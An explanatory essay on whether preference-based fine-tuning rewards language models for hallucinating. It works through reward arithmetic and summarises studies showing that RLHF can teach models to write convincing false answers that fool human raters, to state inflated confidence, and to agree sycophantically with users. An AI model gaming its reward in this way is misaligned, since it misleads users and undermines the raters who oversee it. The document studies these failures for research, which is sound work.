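# Can better training data or architectures remove the incentive to hallucinate created by preference-based fine-tuning?

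## The claim and how it could be tested

A language model hallucinates when it presents a plausible false statement as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond with a date only if it knew. In three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

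One explanation for hallucinations is preference-based fine-tuning, a late stage of training in which people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. If people prefer a confident wrong date to an admission of ignorance, training rewards the model for inventing dates. People often add the stronger claim that better data and better architectures will not help as long as the reward stays the same. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), an experimental study of invented references, attributes roughly this view to Kalai and colleagues, describing hallucination as the equilibrium of a bad scoring rule "rather than a defect that more data removes". The claim combines arithmetic with an empirical prediction, and the two are easy to confuse.

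### One question, three stages of training

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a private person's birthday, which appears nowhere in the model's training text.

Developers first produce a base model through pretraining, in which the model learns from a very large text corpus to predict each next word from the words before it. The corpus contains many sentences of the form "X was born on ...", nearly all of which continue with a date. The model therefore puts most of its probability on dates even when nothing in the corpus favours one day over another for a particular person. It spreads that probability thinly over the calendar, so whichever date it produces has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Such wrong answers don't require errors in the corpus. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this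 point for error-free text.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model is trained further on example answers and learns to respond like an assistant by imitating them. If every example question gets a specific answer, the model learns to give specific answers and keeps producing dates for the birthday question. If some examples answer similar questions with "I don't know", the model may learn to abstain, that is, to decline to answer. But the examples carry no scores, so the procedure doesn't measure how much worse a false date would be than the example answer.

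The scores come from preference-based fine-tuning, in which a labeller (a person or another model) compares two answers to the same question and picks the better one. In the birthday example, one answer might give "15 June" in a friendly sentence and the other might admit ignorance. The labeller cannot look up an unlisted birthday either, so they have to judge by how the answers read. If labellers pick the date often enough, the model has an incentive to hallucinate, because guessing when it does not know the answer earns a higher reward, on average, than admitting ignorance.

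Whether labellers choose this way is disputed. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) asserts that a plausible fabrication is rewarded more than an admission of ignorance, while *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) says the effect of human feedback on hallucination is still debated.

### From labels to a reward

Before the labels can train anything, they have to become numbers. The usual formula is

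P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here r(a) is the reward of answer a, a single number, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer with a lead of 1 point wins 73% of comparisons, and one with a lead of 3 points wins 95%. Developers train a reward model to assign these rewards, adjusting it until the answers that labellers chose tend to get higher rewards than the ones they rejected. They then train the language model towards answers with high rewards. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

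The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score changes no probability. The labels therefore measure how a false date compares with the answers it was paired with, but cannot establish that it is bad in itself. If labellers choose a false date over "I don't know" in 60% of pairs, the false date scores higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points. If no pair in the data compares a false date with an abstention, the relation between their scores depends on how the reward model generalises from other pairs.

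The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists the conditions under which preferences fit one utility function, and points out that real preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing and have several dimensions. The reward r is a single number, so it is an approximation even of the labellers' own judgement.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a reward model, which might look like a way out of the problem. It is not one, and the reason takes a few lines of algebra. RLHF does not normally maximise reward alone. It also charges the model for drifting away from a reference model, usually the one that supervised fine-tuning produced, at a rate β. The best policy under that combined objective gives each answer the probability

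π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) · e^(r(a)/β),

where π_ref(a) is the reference model's probability for the same answer. Solving for the reward gives r(a) = β log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the question. Put this into the preference formula and the constant cancels, because only differences count. What remains connects the labels directly with the model's own probabilities, and DPO adjusts those probabilities until they fit the labels. The reward has not gone away; it now takes the form of a change in probability. The two methods differ in practice, since DPO commonly works from a fixed set of pairs while RLHF scores fresh answers as training goes on. But a labeller who prefers the false date raises its probability relative to the abstention under both.

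### When guessing pays

Let C be the reward for a correct answer, W for a wrong one and A for an abstention, and let p be the probability that the model's answer is right. Answering earns pC + (1 − p)W on average. Abstaining earns A. Answering therefore pays when

pC + (1 − p)W > A,

which rearranges to p(C − W) > A − W. As long as correct answers earn more than wrong ones, both sides can be divided by C − W:

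p > t = (A − W)/(C − W).

t is the correctness threshold. Kalai and colleagues use the term for test scoring, where a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and an error −L, so t = L/(1 + L). If each error loses 3 points, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being correct is above 75%. Plain accuracy has no penalty for errors, so W and A are equal, t is zero, and any chance of being right makes answering worthwhile. Their argument is about scores of that kind and how developers use them to select models, not about preference labels, and they list RLHF among the methods that have reduced hallucination.

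Unlike accuracy scoring, preference labels can rank a wrong answer above an abstention. Suppose, for illustration, that C = 1, W = 0.4 and A = 0.3. These values are not extreme. By the preference formula, the false answer's lead of 0.1 means that labellers choose it over the abstention in only 52.5% of pairs. The threshold is then −0.1/0.6, or about −0.17. Every probability is above that, so the model does best by always answering, even when it is certain to be wrong.

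Suppose the model has learned the answers to 60% of questions, and better data raises that share to 90%. For simplicity, assume it always answers those questions correctly and the rest falsely. False answers then fall from 40% of all questions to 10%, which users would notice and welcome, but the model still gives a false answer to every question whose answer it hasn't learned.

Changing the reward does something else. With W = −1 and the other two values as before, t becomes 1.3/2 = 0.65, and the model abstains on every question it does not know. (In terms of labels, this reward corresponds to labellers choosing the false answer over the abstention in about 21% of pairs.)

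| Reward for a wrong answer | Questions the model knows | False answers, share of all questions | False answers, share of unknown questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| W = 0.4 | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| W = 0.4 | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| W = −1 | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| W = −1 | 90% | 0% | 0% |

Real questions also fall in between, and on these, better data can increase the number of false answers. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being right on some class of questions. With t at 0.65, it abstains and makes no false statements about them. If better data raises p to 80%, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining, so the model answers, and a fifth of its answers are false.

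The example leaves out three complications, and not all of them favour the claim.

If labellers cannot tell a right date from a wrong one, C equals W and the division above would be by zero. The comparison then no longer depends on p. The model scores higher by answering if the shared score for dates is above A, and by abstaining if it is below A. Unlisted birthdays are questions of this kind, so improving the model's knowledge could not change its incentive to answer or abstain.

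Another complication is how often the incentive applies. When 40% of questions are unknown, always answering earns an average of 0.76 per question under the original reward, against 0.72 for abstaining on the unknown ones. When only 10% are unknown, the averages are 0.94 and 0.93. The gap on each unknown question is still 0.1, but such questions come up a quarter as often during fine-tuning. This weaker signal might change the model less, and the threshold formula has no term for how often unknown questions occur.

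The formula also assumes that the model purely maximises reward, which the β penalty prevents. By the expression for π(a) above, training multiplies the reference model's odds of giving a false date rather than abstaining by e^((W − A)/β), which is about 2.7 when W − A and β are both 0.1. A model that abstained on 90% of such questions after supervised fine-tuning would still abstain on about 77%. So abstention learned from good example answers can survive a mildly bad reward. The incentive makes guessing more likely but not necessarily more common than abstaining, and the effect grows very quickly with a larger gap or a smaller β.

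### What the claim says, and what it assumes

The claim is that data and architecture change p, while the reward sets t. Since the formula for t does not include p, improving p does not change the incentive.

As a statement about incentives, this is close to true by definition, so it needs no experiment. It is still unclear whether the labels developers actually use put t at or below zero, whether models behave as t predicts, and whether p and t are as separate as the sentence implies.

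An economics paper, *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026), studies a decision-maker who receives a probability from a predictor and acts when it exceeds τ = c_FP/(c_FP + c_FN), where c_FP is the penalty for acting wrongly and c_FN the penalty for wrongly holding back. If answering is the act, a wrong answer is worth A − W less than abstaining, and abstaining when the answer would have been right loses C − A. Substituting these gives (A − W)/(C − W), the same correctness threshold as before. Gans recommends, under certain conditions, that developers train the predictor without such penalties and apply them afterwards, because changing the training loss also changes what the algorithm learns. Penalties built into training, together with the usual controls on model complexity, can compress the learned probabilities until cases that belonged on opposite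 sides of the threshold get nearly the same score, and no later choice of threshold can then separate them.

His argument concerns a different setting, but if it extends to language models, a reward for confident answers might damage the model's estimate of p, its chance of being right, as well as its rule for acting on that estimate. Some evidence for this comes from Kalai and colleagues, who reprint plots of GPT-4's calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right, before and after reinforcement learning. The pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and they note that models may become less calibrated after the later training. Correcting the reward may therefore require restoring the estimate as well as changing the threshold for answering, because a model with no usable estimate of p cannot abstain in the right places under any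 reward.

### Three meanings of better data

"Better data" can refer to the pretraining corpus. A larger or cleaner corpus raises p for the facts it covers and, according to the claim, has no other effect.

"Better training data" can also refer to the examples in supervised fine-tuning, which can show the model when to answer and when to abstain. These examples change the behaviour that preference-based fine-tuning starts from, which matters more when β is larger, but they do not change the reward for a false answer.

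"Data" can also refer to the preference labels, and then the claim fails, because the labels determine the reward. If developers give labellers the correct answers to check against, or tell them to rank an honest "I don't know" above a wrong date, then W falls relative to A and t rises, so better data has removed the incentive or at least reduced it. Lambert, in *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF, traces a related fault, the tendency of models to agree with their users, to preference data that overweights "supportive and confident over accurate and calibrated". Better labels can correct a fault in the labels, even if good ones are expensive. So anyone who asserts that better data cannot remove the incentive has to mean the corpus or the fine-tuning examples, and some of the disagreement about the claim may arise because people use "data" to mean different things.

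"Better architecture" is similarly ambiguous, since the reward model has an architecture too. Lambert describes experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton on the effects of optimizing too much against a learned reward. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judgement, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on its labels. As training against a smaller model continued, the score that model gave kept rising, while the stand-in's score rose and then fell. With larger reward models, the decline came later and was gentler. That is a benefit, but the stand-in's preferences were correct by assumption. If labellers prefer confident errors, a larger reward model may reproduce that preference more faithfully.

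### A two-by-two test

The cleanest test would vary the reward independently of the data or architecture. Developers would train four versions of a model: one with improved data or architecture, one with a changed reward, one with both changes, and one with neither. "Data" here has to exclude the preference labels, or the two factors overlap. The changed reward might come from new labels that rank false answers below abstentions, or it might be a verifiable reward, which a program computes by checking the answer against a known truth. Everything else should stay fixed, including the prompts and the amount of preference-based fine-tuning, because more fine-tuning moves a model further towards answers that earn a high reward.

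The test should measure the share of false answers among questions the model cannot answer. The more familiar measure, the share of false answers among all questions, combines how much the model knows with how readily it guesses when it does not know. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar distinction between a model that fails to express its uncertainty and one that guesses wrong, in a talk reported by The Decoder. If false answers fall from 40% to 10% of all questions, the model may have learned more facts while guessing as readily as before. It could equally have learned nothing new but begun to abstain on three quarters of the questions it does not know. Only the first model still behaves as the claim predicts. There will always be unknown questions to test because, according to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, some real-world questions are unanswerable regardless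 of a model's size or its ability to search and reason.

There are two ways to choose the questions, and each has a drawback. The first is to use a fixed set that no version can answer, such as unlisted birthdays, which keeps p near 1/365 in all four versions. However, a model might learn to recognise that type of question by its wording, and abstain on birthdays while still inventing court cases. The second is to make each version answer a large pool of questions many times, and keep the ones it almost never gets right. The sets then differ between versions, because the questions the improved model still gets wrong are the harder ones from the old model's set. A careful study would use both methods. It would also count how often each version answers questions that it does know, since a useless model that responds "I don't know" to everything would also give no false answers.

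If the claim is right, results should follow the pattern in the table above. The share of unknown questions that get false answers should stay about the same when the data or architecture improves but the reward does not change. Changing the reward should make that share much smaller, with either the old or the new data. Actual rates would fall between 100% and 0%, because the penalty for drifting from the reference model makes both results less extreme.

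Two results would count against the claim. First, better data or architecture alone might make the model abstain on most of what it does not know, even under a reward that still favours guessing over abstaining. The incentive would then still exist but would no longer produce the behaviour it was supposed to explain, and the claim would lose its practical force. Second, changing the reward might make little difference in either column. The reward would then not be what drives the false answers, and the explanation would have to lie in pretraining or in the fine-tuning examples. Before drawing that conclusion, one would want to check that the new reward scores false answers below abstentions on the test questions, since a reward model can learn the new labels badly.

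A mixed result is also quite possible, in which the changed reward works only in combination with the improved model. This would fit the worry about calibration, because the old model would have an incentive to abstain but no reliable way of detecting when it should. The developer would then need both changes.

Among existing experiments, *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* comes close to this design. It points out that Kalai and colleagues name both capability and incentive as causes but do not separate them empirically, and it tries to separate them by varying the questions. Some questions concern real but obscure references, and others have no answer. The model's ability to retrieve the fact is nearly the same in both cases, but the honest response differs. This keeps p roughly constant, as the test requires, but comparing questions cannot show how a different corpus or reward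 would have changed the same model.

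## What preference labels reward

A direct test of whether preference labels favour guessing would use pairs in which one answer is a guess that the experimenter knows is wrong and the other is "I don't know". The main experiments instead measure how reward models score stated confidence and how often people approve of false answers. These results give a fair idea of W, the reward for a wrong answer, but very little information about A, the reward for abstaining.

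### Stated confidence and the reward model

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) used RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models that gives one chosen and one rejected answer to each question. They added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to every answer, with a random number from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low, and explained the scale in an instruction before the question. They then had reward models score two copies of the same rejected answer that differed only in the confidence number. In a harder test, they gave the high number to the rejected answer and the low number to the chosen one.

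| Reward model | Chosen answer scores higher, no confidence stated | Confident copy of a rejected answer scores higher | Confident rejected answer beats hesitant chosen one |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 92% | 87% | 59% |
| Llama-3-8b-rm-mixture | 83% | 94% | 52% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 75% | 59% | 36% |

ArmoRM ranked the answers correctly in 92% of the original pairs, but a made-up number reversed the ranking in most of them. The effect is much weaker in Tulu-2-DPO-7B, whose reward is calculated from how DPO training changed the model's probabilities. So the bias is common, but its strength varies a lot between reward models.

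The table doesn't prove that labellers like confident falsehoods. A rejected answer in RewardBench is one that lost a comparison, perhaps because it was rude or rambling, and some rejected answers contain no false statement. The percentages also record only which copy scored higher, so they show the direction of the bias but not its size. And a low-confidence copy still answers the question, for example with a date followed by "Confidence: 2", whereas an abstaining model would have given no date.

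The origin of the bias is also unclear. Leng and colleagues point out that the usual preference datasets contain hardly any answers with an explicit confidence score, so labellers rarely, if ever, chose between "Confidence: 9" and "Confidence: 2". The reward models must have generalised from something else, perhaps from hedged answers that lost to assertive ones. If so, the bias comes partly from what the labels leave out, and a developer could try to fill that gap with new pairs.

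### Two corrections that use no answer key

Leng and colleagues did just that. Their first correction, PPO-M, takes its name from proximal policy optimization (PPO), for years the usual algorithm for the reinforcement-learning step of RLHF. They made four copies of each training pair, the chosen answer y⁺ and the rejected answer y⁻ with high and low confidence each, and trained the reward model R further to minimise

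−[log σ(R(y⁺, high) − R(y⁺, low)) + log σ(R(y⁻, low) − R(y⁻, high))].

The loss falls when high confidence raises the score of a chosen answer and lowers the score of a rejected one. After training with this loss, Llama-3-8b-rm-mixture gave the confident copy of a rejected answer the higher score in 38% of cases, down from 94%. It ranked answers with no stated confidence about as well as before.

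PPO-C, the other correction, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score during training. The program removes the confidence line, obtains a score r̂ for the bare answer, and computes

reward = r̂ + 2(r̂ − m)(s − 0.5),

where m is a running average of recent scores and s is the stated confidence, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. An answer that scores 1 point below average loses 0.8 points if the model states a confidence of 0.9, and gains 0.8 if it states 0.1. Above the average, the signs are reversed.

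They trained Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B with each method and tested them on six datasets, with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 24 comparisons. Their main measure was expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. PPO-M had a lower error than ordinary PPO in 23 of the 24 comparisons, and PPO-C had a lower error in all 24. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama3-8B with step-by-step reasoning had a calibration error of 25.7 points after ordinary PPO, 19.1 after PPO-M and 15.5 after PPO-C. Its accuracy was 73.9%, 77.0% and 76.4%, respectively. Across all comparisons, the change in accuracy with PPO-M was between a loss of 2 points and a gain of 7, and scores on two tests of general conversation stayed close to those of ordinary PPO.

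The same results only partly support the premise. The paper describes ordinary PPO as damaging calibration, but PPO raised the calibration error above the supervised model's in only 11 of the 24 comparisons, eight of them with Mistral-7B. One likely reason is that the prompts for ordinary PPO never asked for a confidence score, so the reward model's bias toward high confidence scores had little effect. When the prompts did ask for confidence and the reward model was uncorrected, the error exceeded the supervised model's in 15 of 24 comparisons, which fits the premise better but is still far from a uniform effect.

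Lowering calibration error also doesn't necessarily help a model choose which answers to withhold. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and always claims 90% confidence. If it learns to claim 60% every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is no guide to which answers are wrong. To be useful for abstention, confidence must be higher on right answers than on wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, where 0.5 is pure chance. PPO-M and PPO-C mostly taught the models to claim less confidence. PPO-M raised the AUC above that of ordinary PPO in 13 of 24 comparisons and PPO-C in 16, and every value for either method was between 0.48 and 0.70.

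A version for DPO did better here. It raised Mistral-7B's AUC in all 12 comparisons, including from 0.53 to 0.72 on GSM8K with reasoning. It also cut the calibration error on that test from 42 points to 19, although ordinary DPO on the same extra data cut it to 35.

Neither correction uses information about whether an answer is true. PPO-M counts the chosen answer as correct, and PPO-C counts an answer as correct if it scores above average. That is reasonable for many questions. But if labellers chose a false birthday over an admission of ignorance, PPO-M would train the reward model to score that birthday higher when the model states it with confidence. The method corrects a reward model that has overgeneralised from decent labels, but it does not help when the labellers were fooled.

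### Raters who cannot check

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how easily labellers are fooled. The models, LLaMA-2-7B and Deepseek-Coder-7B, are small and old by now, but real people judged the answers and the experimenters knew which answers were right, which is an unusual strength.

One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice, and raters had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The other task used APPS, a set of programming problems. Raters had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own test cases. The 35 raters for the reading task were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and the ten for programming were students with experience in Python. Raters earned more for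 correct judgements.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues ran RLHF with two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of arguments like these, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two models' answers. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so they imitated the raters instead. Because raters in a pilot study wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program, they set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise.

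Approval rose by 6.0 points with the task-specific reward model, 9.4 points with the Chatbot Arena one and 14.3 points in programming, while true correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward, raters' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing. The share of wrong outputs that raters accepted as right (the false-positive rate) rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the task-specific reward, from 46.7% to 70.2% with the Chatbot Arena reward, and from 29.6% to 47.9% in programming.

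Wen and colleagues computed the false-positive rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, in case the errors left after training were on harder questions that anyone would struggle with. The raters also made an effort. They used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on those written before RLHF.

Training made the reading model's wrong answers coherent. Both versions invented evidence, but the earlier one often produced nonsense or argued for one option and ended up defending the other. For a question about open-access journals, the trained version hallucinated in the ordinary sense by inventing quotations full of statistics, and the rater accepted the answer because of them.

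As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the model on true correctness instead of an imitation of human judgement. Correctness improved, and the model misled raters far less often. The problem therefore came from a reward the model could earn with false answers, not from reinforcement learning itself.

### How many errors raters must catch

None of these models could abstain, so the experiment doesn't measure whether guessing beats admitting ignorance. It does measure the quantity on which that depends. Suppose that an answer earns 1 if the rater believes it and −1 if the rater catches an error, and that an abstention earns 0.3. If raters catch a share d of wrong answers, a wrong answer earns on average

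W = (1 − d)·1 + d·(−1) = 1 − 2d.

With C = 1 and A = 0.3, the correctness threshold becomes

t = (0.3 − 1 + 2d)/(2d) = 1 − 0.35/d.

If raters catch every error, t is 0.65 and the model should answer only when it is fairly sure. If they catch half, t drops to 0.3. It reaches zero at d = 0.35, and below that the model does better on average by answering than by abstaining, even if it knows nothing about the question. For a rater who cannot look up a birthday, d is close to zero unless a precise date for an obscure person makes them suspicious.

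Raters also reject some right answers. If they reject a share f of them, C falls to 1 − 2f and the threshold becomes (d − 0.35)/(d − f), as long as d is larger than f. These false alarms therefore make the model more cautious when d is above 0.35, but d must still exceed 0.35 before abstaining can score higher than answering.

The share of errors that raters catch is one minus the false-positive rate. In the reading task with the task-specific reward, it fell from 59% before RLHF to 35% afterwards. Under the assumed scores, the training lowered the threshold t from 0.41 to almost exactly zero. The scores are invented and the raters were judging correctness, not comparing guesses with abstentions, so the zero is a coincidence and only the direction of the change is meaningful. The claim about better data assumes that t depends only on the reward and stays fixed while the model improves. With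 imperfect raters, t also depends on how often they miss the model's errors, which training can change.

Errors can also become harder to spot when training uses no preference labels. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. They call a hallucination elusive if people often miss it or need a long time to spot it, such as a claim that a boat is wooden when the picture barely shows the material. They trained LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B with a reward for correct answers, without preference labels, and its accuracy on their test rose from 61% to 77%. Ten people, who did not know which version had written each sentence, then looked at 100 false sentences from each version. They detected 70% of the original model's hallucinations and 60% of the trained model's.

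Training removed 58% of the model's errors on questions about obvious hallucinations but only 36% on elusive ones, so the remaining errors were harder to spot on average. This could happen without the model learning to persuade anyone. The evidence is thin, since it comes from ten raters and one model, but the same shift is plausible with any improvement that fixes easy mistakes first, as a better pretraining corpus may well do.

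| Experiment | Errors caught before | Errors caught after | t before | t after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward (Wen and colleagues) | 59% | 35% | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward (Wen and colleagues) | 53% | 30% | 0.34 | −0.17 |
| Programming (Wen and colleagues) | 70% | 52% | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Images, reward for correctness (Pang and colleagues) | 70% | 60% | 0.50 | 0.42 |

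The thresholds in the last two columns all use the invented scores above. If those scores are even roughly right, a developer who improves a model with better data and then collects new preference labels on its answers could give it a stronger incentive to guess than before, because the better data would have raised p and lowered t.

Pang and colleagues also tried to fix this by increasing the penalty for wrong answers on questions where people had been less accurate, so that errors people were likely to miss lowered the reward more. With this reward, people detected 77% of the model's remaining hallucinations, and accuracy rose slightly, to 79%. The method needs reference answers and human accuracy figures for the training questions, which makes it much more expensive than asking people which answer they prefer.

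### How a small preference grows

Even a slightly higher reward for guessing can make a model guess much more often. Training multiplies the odds of guessing on an unknown question by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the reward for a guess minus the reward for abstaining, and β is the penalty for drifting from the starting model. In the earlier false birthday example, the gap and β were both 0.1, so training multiplied the odds by about 2.7. With the same β, a gap of 0.5 multiplies the odds by e⁵, or about 148.

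| Unknown questions on which the model guesses, before training | After training, gap 0.1 | After training, gap 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 60% |
| 10% | 23% | 94% |
| 50% | 73% | 99% |

By the usual preference formula, a reward gap of 0.5 means labellers pick the guess over the abstention in 62% of pairs. This mild preference is enough to move a model from guessing on one in ten unknown questions to guessing on nearly all of them.

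Better fine-tuning examples can lower a model's starting rate of guessing, and the benefit may be large, but they don't change the multiplier. With a gap of 0.5, a model would have to start by guessing on fewer than one in a thousand unknown questions to end up guessing on 10% of them.

The figures assume that training reaches its optimum, which real training may not do. The values for the gap and β are also illustrative, and only their ratio matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. The measurements by Leng and colleagues can't supply the actual size of the gap, because they show which answer scored higher but not by how much.

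In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) give a more general account of the same amplification. They study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but their central theorem holds for any behaviour that one can flag in an answer, including guessing. They prove that when the pressure to raise reward is weak (a large β, in the notation used here), a behaviour becomes more common if it meets the mean-gap condition, meaning that answers that show it have a higher average reward than answers that do not. They also trace this gap to the labels. Only mixed pairs affect it, which for hallucination would be pairs of a guess and an abstention. If the preference formula fits the labels, the gap has the same sign as the log-odds that labellers prefer the guess, averaged over these pairs.

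A few comparisons in which labellers overwhelmingly reject a guess can outweigh many in which they narrowly prefer one, so it isn't quite enough to ask whether labellers usually prefer guesses.

Under stronger optimization, training can increase guessing even when the average guess has a lower reward than an abstention. Suppose an abstention has reward 0, one guess in twenty is so well written that it has reward 0.5, and the other guesses have reward −0.1. The average guess then has reward −0.07. With β = 1, training slightly reduces guessing, from 10% of unknown questions to 9.5%. With β = 0.1, it raises guessing to 46%, because the exponential gives the few convincing guesses much more weight than the rest. Labels that favor abstention on average can therefore still produce convincing hallucinations, which the trained models of Wen and colleagues had learned to write.

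Shapira and colleagues measured how common such gaps are for sycophancy. For each of many questions, they sampled 64 answers that went along with a user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The answers that went along with the mistake had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more frequent on those questions as the number of candidates grew, and less frequent on the others.

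The result supports the claim that preference labels reward pleasing falsehoods, but only in a large minority of cases. On most of the questions, the reward models favoured correction. Preference labels may well reward guessing in only some cases too, though the share could be larger because an invented fact about an obscure person is harder to catch than a user's mistake, which a labeller can often recognise or look up. We can't determine that share from the sycophancy experiment.

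### Evidence that points the other way

RLHF doesn't reliably make hallucination worse, which it should do if preference labels rewarded guessing strongly and across the board. In OpenAI's 2022 evaluation of InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF, GPT-3 made up information in 41% of cases on tasks where the answer should rest only on a supplied text. With supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, the rate was 17%, lower than GPT-3's but higher than the 8% with supervised fine-tuning alone.

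InstructGPT hallucinates less than half as often as GPT-3, but about twice as often as the supervised model (17% against 8%). The comparison with the supervised model is the relevant one for the incentive because it isolates the preference stage, and the increase is about what a small reward gap would produce in the formula above. It occurred on tasks where labellers could check the answer against the text, which should have discouraged invention. But this is a single comparison, and other things may differ between the two models. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3.

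People also often cite GPT-4's loss of calibration as evidence. In the plots that Kalai and colleagues reprint, the model's expected calibration error on multiple-choice questions rose from 0.007 after pretraining to 0.074 after reinforcement learning. The amplification formula could explain this. Suppose a model puts 70% on one of two options and is right 70% of the time in such cases. If training multiplies the odds of the favoured option by 2.7, its probability becomes 86%. The model is now overconfident by 16 points, but it still prefers the same answer, so that answer is wrong just as often as before. Multiple-choice questions also leave no room to abstain. The plots therefore don't show that the trained model made more false statements.

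A more recent result is harder to fit with the premise, because preference-based training did not visibly make the model less honest. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a strong public reward model. In runs with no adjustment to the reward, training did not change the model's stated confidence, its accuracy on TriviaQA (a set of general-knowledge questions), or its ability to express more confidence in right answers than in wrong ones.

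One reason for caution is that the experiment started from an Instruct model, which Meta had already fine-tuned to act as an assistant, partly with preference data. Any bias from that earlier training would have been present from the start, so it would not show up as a change. The experiment does establish that a further round of RLHF need not make matters worse, at least with this reward model and this amount of training.

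Together with the uneven calibration results of Leng and colleagues, this makes it hard to argue that preference-based fine-tuning always creates an incentive to hallucinate. The incentive seems to depend on the questions, on how labellers can check the answers, and on the reward model. It is strongest where a false answer looks as good as a true one, which is also where ordinary human evaluation is least likely to reveal it.

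### Would better labels be enough?

If a gap of 0.5 in favour of guessing multiplies the odds of guessing by 148, the same gap in favour of abstaining divides them by 148. A model that guessed on half of its unknown questions would then guess on less than 1% of them. By the preference formula, labellers would only have to choose the abstention in 62% of pairs, provided that they preferred it to convincing guesses as well as clumsy ones.

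Such labels are expensive to collect and become outdated. The next model may not make the errors that raters catch today, and its new errors may be subtler, so new pairs should come from the latest model's answers.

Reward models tend to favour long answers, and developers often counter this by subtracting points for length. When Lamparth and colleagues did so, with a penalty of up to 8 points per 100 tokens, average answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became less predictive of whether it was right, with AUC falling from 0.72 to 0.65. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. Four repetitions of each setting gave this pattern, and the runs without a penalty did not show it.

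They call this reward bias substitution. The reward model loosely associates both length and confidence with quality, and when length was penalized, training increased confidence instead. Their explanation is that qualifications take up words, so a penalty on length discourages hedging.

A correction aimed at false confidence could backfire in a similar way. If new labels rank "I don't know" above a wrong date, the model might learn to abstain where it should. It might also learn to state the same wrong date in cautious phrases that labellers find honest, or to abstain on difficult questions it could have answered. The last two outcomes are guesses, and the length experiment is not evidence for either. But it does show that a developer who fixes one fault in a reward learns little about related faults.

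Lamparth and colleagues prove that testing a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of answers, however thoroughly, is not enough to establish whether the correction will work. They construct four cases with the same original reward, corrected reward, true quality scores and test answers, and vary only the language model at the start of training. Every test on the fixed answers gives identical results in all four cases, but after training, the correction has worked cleanly in one, worked with side effects in another, shifted the bias in the third and overshot in the last. A developer can distinguish the cases only by training a model (or at least selecting its highest-scoring answers) and examining what it then produces, including features that the correction did not target. Lamparth and colleagues found that none of 30 published works on correcting such biases reported enough to rule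 out substitution.

Shapira and colleagues propose a narrower correction than relabelling everything, and it could apply to guessing. The developer subtracts a fixed amount from the reward of each answer that shows the unwanted behaviour, just enough to keep the behaviour from becoming more common than it was before preference training. They prove that no other correction with that guarantee changes the trained model less. Using it against sycophancy requires detecting agreement with a false belief. Using it against hallucination would require detecting that the model does not know the answer to the question it is answering, which labellers have trouble seeing. Even with the correction, a model that guessed too often before preference training would continue to do so.

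Some researchers doubt that repairing the reward addresses the cause of hallucination. In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) model a language model as an agent that picks the best action given its beliefs about how feedback works, and updates those beliefs using only the feedback its actions produce. If the beliefs are too simple, for instance because they cannot separate approval from accuracy, the agent may settle into a bad habit that its experience keeps confirming. They argue that hallucination can persist for this reason, and that safe behaviour appears or disappears at sharp boundaries rather than improving steadily as the reward improves. They propose changing what the model can believe about its environment, and report supporting behavioural experiments on six model families.

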